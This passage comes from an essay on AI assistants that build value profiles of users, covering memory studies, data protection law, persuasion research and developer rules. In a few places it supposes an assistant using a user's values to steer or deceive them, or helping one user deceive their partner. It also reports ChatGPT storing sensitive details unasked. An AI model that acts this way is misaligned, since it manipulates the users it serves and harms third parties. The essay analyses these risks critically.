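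Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o classify the contents. It found psychological information in 52% of entries, most often a wish or goal, less often an intention, emotion or belief. One entry recorded a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. Knowing of such a fear would help an assistant advise the job-offer user, but it might be the thing that user least wants on file. GPT-4o also marked 28% of entries as containing personal data under European law, and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health.

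OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were labelled sensitive, but users requested only 84 entries in total. If the labels are right, ChatGPT saved at least about 60 sensitive entries without being asked. The labels are approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators about the legal categories 74% of the time.

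Of the memories Dash and colleagues studied, a model judged 77% to be stated or paraphrased in the conversations and 9% to have weak support or none. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, for example, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Dash and colleagues describe the memories as mostly faithful, saying that 84% are directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure is less useful because they define it as the share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history, which common words will inflate. Even a faithful entry can mislead about values. "Wants a higher salary" may be exactly what the job-offer user said, but it doesn't show what they would give up to get one.

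Condensing what a user says can also make it more sensitive. Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 21% of conversations, and report that memory tended to record passing symptoms as lasting traits. If the job-offer user mentioned sleeping badly since the offer arrived, a system with this fault might record that they have insomnia and keep that record after they have made their decision.

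### How the feature has changed

Both studies counted entries in a system that OpenAI has since reworked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the original feature, launched in April 2024, wrote separate notes during a conversation. In April 2025 the company added a background process that draws on many past chats, and in 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around an improved version of that process. ChatGPT now updates what it remembers about a user as time passes, for instance by changing a planned trip to a past one. The proportion of entries that users request is much less informative now, because OpenAI designed the new system to pick up context without requests.

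Users can see and correct ChatGPT's memory summary, and say which topics ChatGPT should raise. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may leave out details, and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped the reply. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often without deleting the original. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete it from the summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Temporary chats create no memories.

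In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited 87 chatbot apps, identified nine kinds of privacy and security control, and asked 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support how each would affect them. Being able to delete conversations or an account raised willingness to use a chatbot the most, ahead of more technical protections such as processing data only on the user's device. Participants found the technical protections hard to understand and often doubted that any control would work as promised. The study measured reactions to imagined products, so it doesn't show how many people would delete anything.

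Users can also withhold personal details. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite requests to reveal less, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. This works when the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. In the job offer example, it would remove the partner, the debts and the loyalty, and the assistant would again have to guess about the user, as a rater does.

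### Beliefs and health in data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, so a value profile linked to an account is personal data. The law prohibits companies from processing special categories of data, which include political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health, and sexual orientation, unless one of several exceptions applies. For a commercial assistant, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent to a stated purpose.

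Few of Schwartz's 19 values fall clearly inside those categories. But a high score for tradition might reveal someone's religion, since one of the questionnaire's items mentions religious customs, and a profile that combined tradition, tolerance and care for nature could suggest their politics. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can belong to a special category even when they reveal the sensitive fact only indirectly. The case concerned publishing the name of an official's partner, which could disclose the official's sexual orientation. By that reasoning, a man who writes that his husband doesn't want to move has supplied special-category data about his orientation.

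This makes asking easier to justify than inferring. An assistant that asks whether religion bears on the decision can explain why it is asking and obtain consent then. If it instead infers the user's religion from a year of chats, the company needs a legal basis for a conclusion the user may not know has been drawn. The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more data than they need and not to reuse it for incompatible purposes, and gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data. Dash and colleagues' study was possible only because participants used their right to see their data.

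The partner has rights too. Their job, friends and objections may end up in the user's profile, though they never agreed to this and may not know the profile exists.

The United States has no general federal equivalent. California's privacy law counts inferences about a person's preferences, psychological trends and attitudes as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. It also lets people limit some uses of sensitive data, including data on religious or philosophical beliefs.

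### Using a value profile to persuade

A record of what someone cares about can also show which arguments will persuade them. If the new employer ran the assistant and wanted the user to accept the job, the assistant could stress promotion to an ambitious user and the security of a larger firm to a cautious one, without saying anything false. Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for the general danger that an assistant will use its apparent understanding of someone to deceive or misdirect them.

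Experiments have produced different estimates of how much personal information adds to an AI's persuasiveness. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, gender, politics and a few similar facts, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where one side did better. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that personalising the arguments increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. Training a model to persuade and prompting it to include a lot of information had much larger effects.

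Neither study gave the model a measured value profile. The nearest evidence is Wise and colleagues' experiment on defence spending, in which appeals to values were persuasive on average but put many people off. A profile may therefore make a model only modestly more persuasive in a single political conversation. An assistant that advises someone for years about work, money and relationships has many more chances to persuade them, and no experiment of this kind has tested that.

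A designer can reduce the risk by keeping the profile away from anyone with something to sell, and by showing users which of their values an answer relied on. The EU's AI Act also prohibits some of the worst uses, including manipulative techniques that cause significant harm by distorting people's decisions, and exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. It probably doesn't prohibit ordinary salesmanship that appeals to a user's ambition.

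### How far should a user's values govern?

An assistant that simply served its user's priorities could do harm even with no outside interest involved. For example, a user who scores highest on power over other people might ask for help hiding the rent figures from their partner until the partner has agreed to move. The user's profile explains the request, but the deception would harm the partner.

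A harder case is a user who scores highest on humility and caring, but whose partner controls their money and forbids them to take the job. An assistant that followed the profile would help them give in gracefully. Yet their scores may partly reflect years of living with that partner. A friend would probably mention the control, whatever the user said they valued. But an assistant hears only one side and could mistake an ordinary quarrel about money for abuse.

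Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models*, propose settling such questions in three tiers:

1. Governments set restrictions that apply to every model and that nobody can switch off, for example on illegal content.
2. The organisation providing the assistant adds its own restrictions or requirements.
3. Users adapt the assistant as they wish within those limits.

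For the job offer, the third tier would let the user decide how much weight their career gets. The second might require the assistant to mention serious downsides for the partner, and the first might forbid helping with fraud. The scheme specifies who decides, but not what they should decide. Gârbacea's bounded personalisation fits with this, since her list of what should stay the same for everyone could fill the second tier.

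### What developers' own rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written second-tier rules of this kind, and they agree about asking. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of interrupting the user, which is value-of-information reasoning. When the uncertainty is small, the model should state its assumption and carry on. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to look for the most plausible reading of what someone wants, without assuming too much about what they "really" want, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

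OpenAI and Anthropic also limit how their models may influence users. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users towards the model's own agenda, for example by emphasising facts selectively or leaving out relevant ones. An answer built on a value profile is also selective, but it should serve the user's priorities, and it can do that only if the profile is right. Anthropic's test is whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. An assistant could apply that test to the job offer by saying, "I've put your career first because of what you told me in March."

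Anthropic tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and also to care about their long-term flourishing by avoiding flattery and any reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. These instructions can conflict. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Anthropic says Claude should generally favour their autonomy. When others could be hurt, Claude should consider how vulnerable they are and whether they have consented to the risk, which the partner in the rent example has not.

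OpenAI asks its models to support users' ties to other people, and in December 2025 it added principles for users under 18 that put safety ahead of other goals. Users can't control some of its protections. Turning off ChatGPT's memory, for instance, doesn't stop OpenAI from using limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. To protect vulnerable users, an assistant needs some knowledge of who is vulnerable, which is among the most sensitive information it could hold.

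### Whose idea of wellbeing?

Critics can object that such rules let developers impose their own values. A company that tells its assistant to promote flourishing has to decide what flourishing is. Anthropic tries to avoid imposing one view by having Claude draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life, and it counts flattery, isolation and moralising among the things to avoid. But traditions differ on what is good for people, so advice to keep a wide circle of friends may sound like common sense to one user and like an attack on their way of life to another whose religious community keeps apart from outsiders. Zhang and colleagues found that models already lean towards secular values and self-expression, so their judgements about what is healthy may lean the same way. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues' first tier doesn't remove the problem, because governments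 can also impose values, and some would use that power against minorities.

However, an assistant without the rules wouldn't be neutral. It would favour the user over everyone else the decision affects, and would leave the manipulated user with the values that the manipulation had encouraged. The objection is much stronger against rules that require more agreement about how to live. A rule that the assistant should encourage users to be independent of their families requires far more agreement than a rule against helping to deceive the partner, since people of most outlooks object to being deceived.

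Designers could limit their fixed rules to facts, safety and harm to others, and make their views about a good life defaults that users can change. The assistant could also tell users when a rule has overridden their priorities. Someone who asked for help hiding the rent would then learn that the developer forbids it, and wouldn't mistake the refusal for advice based on their own values.
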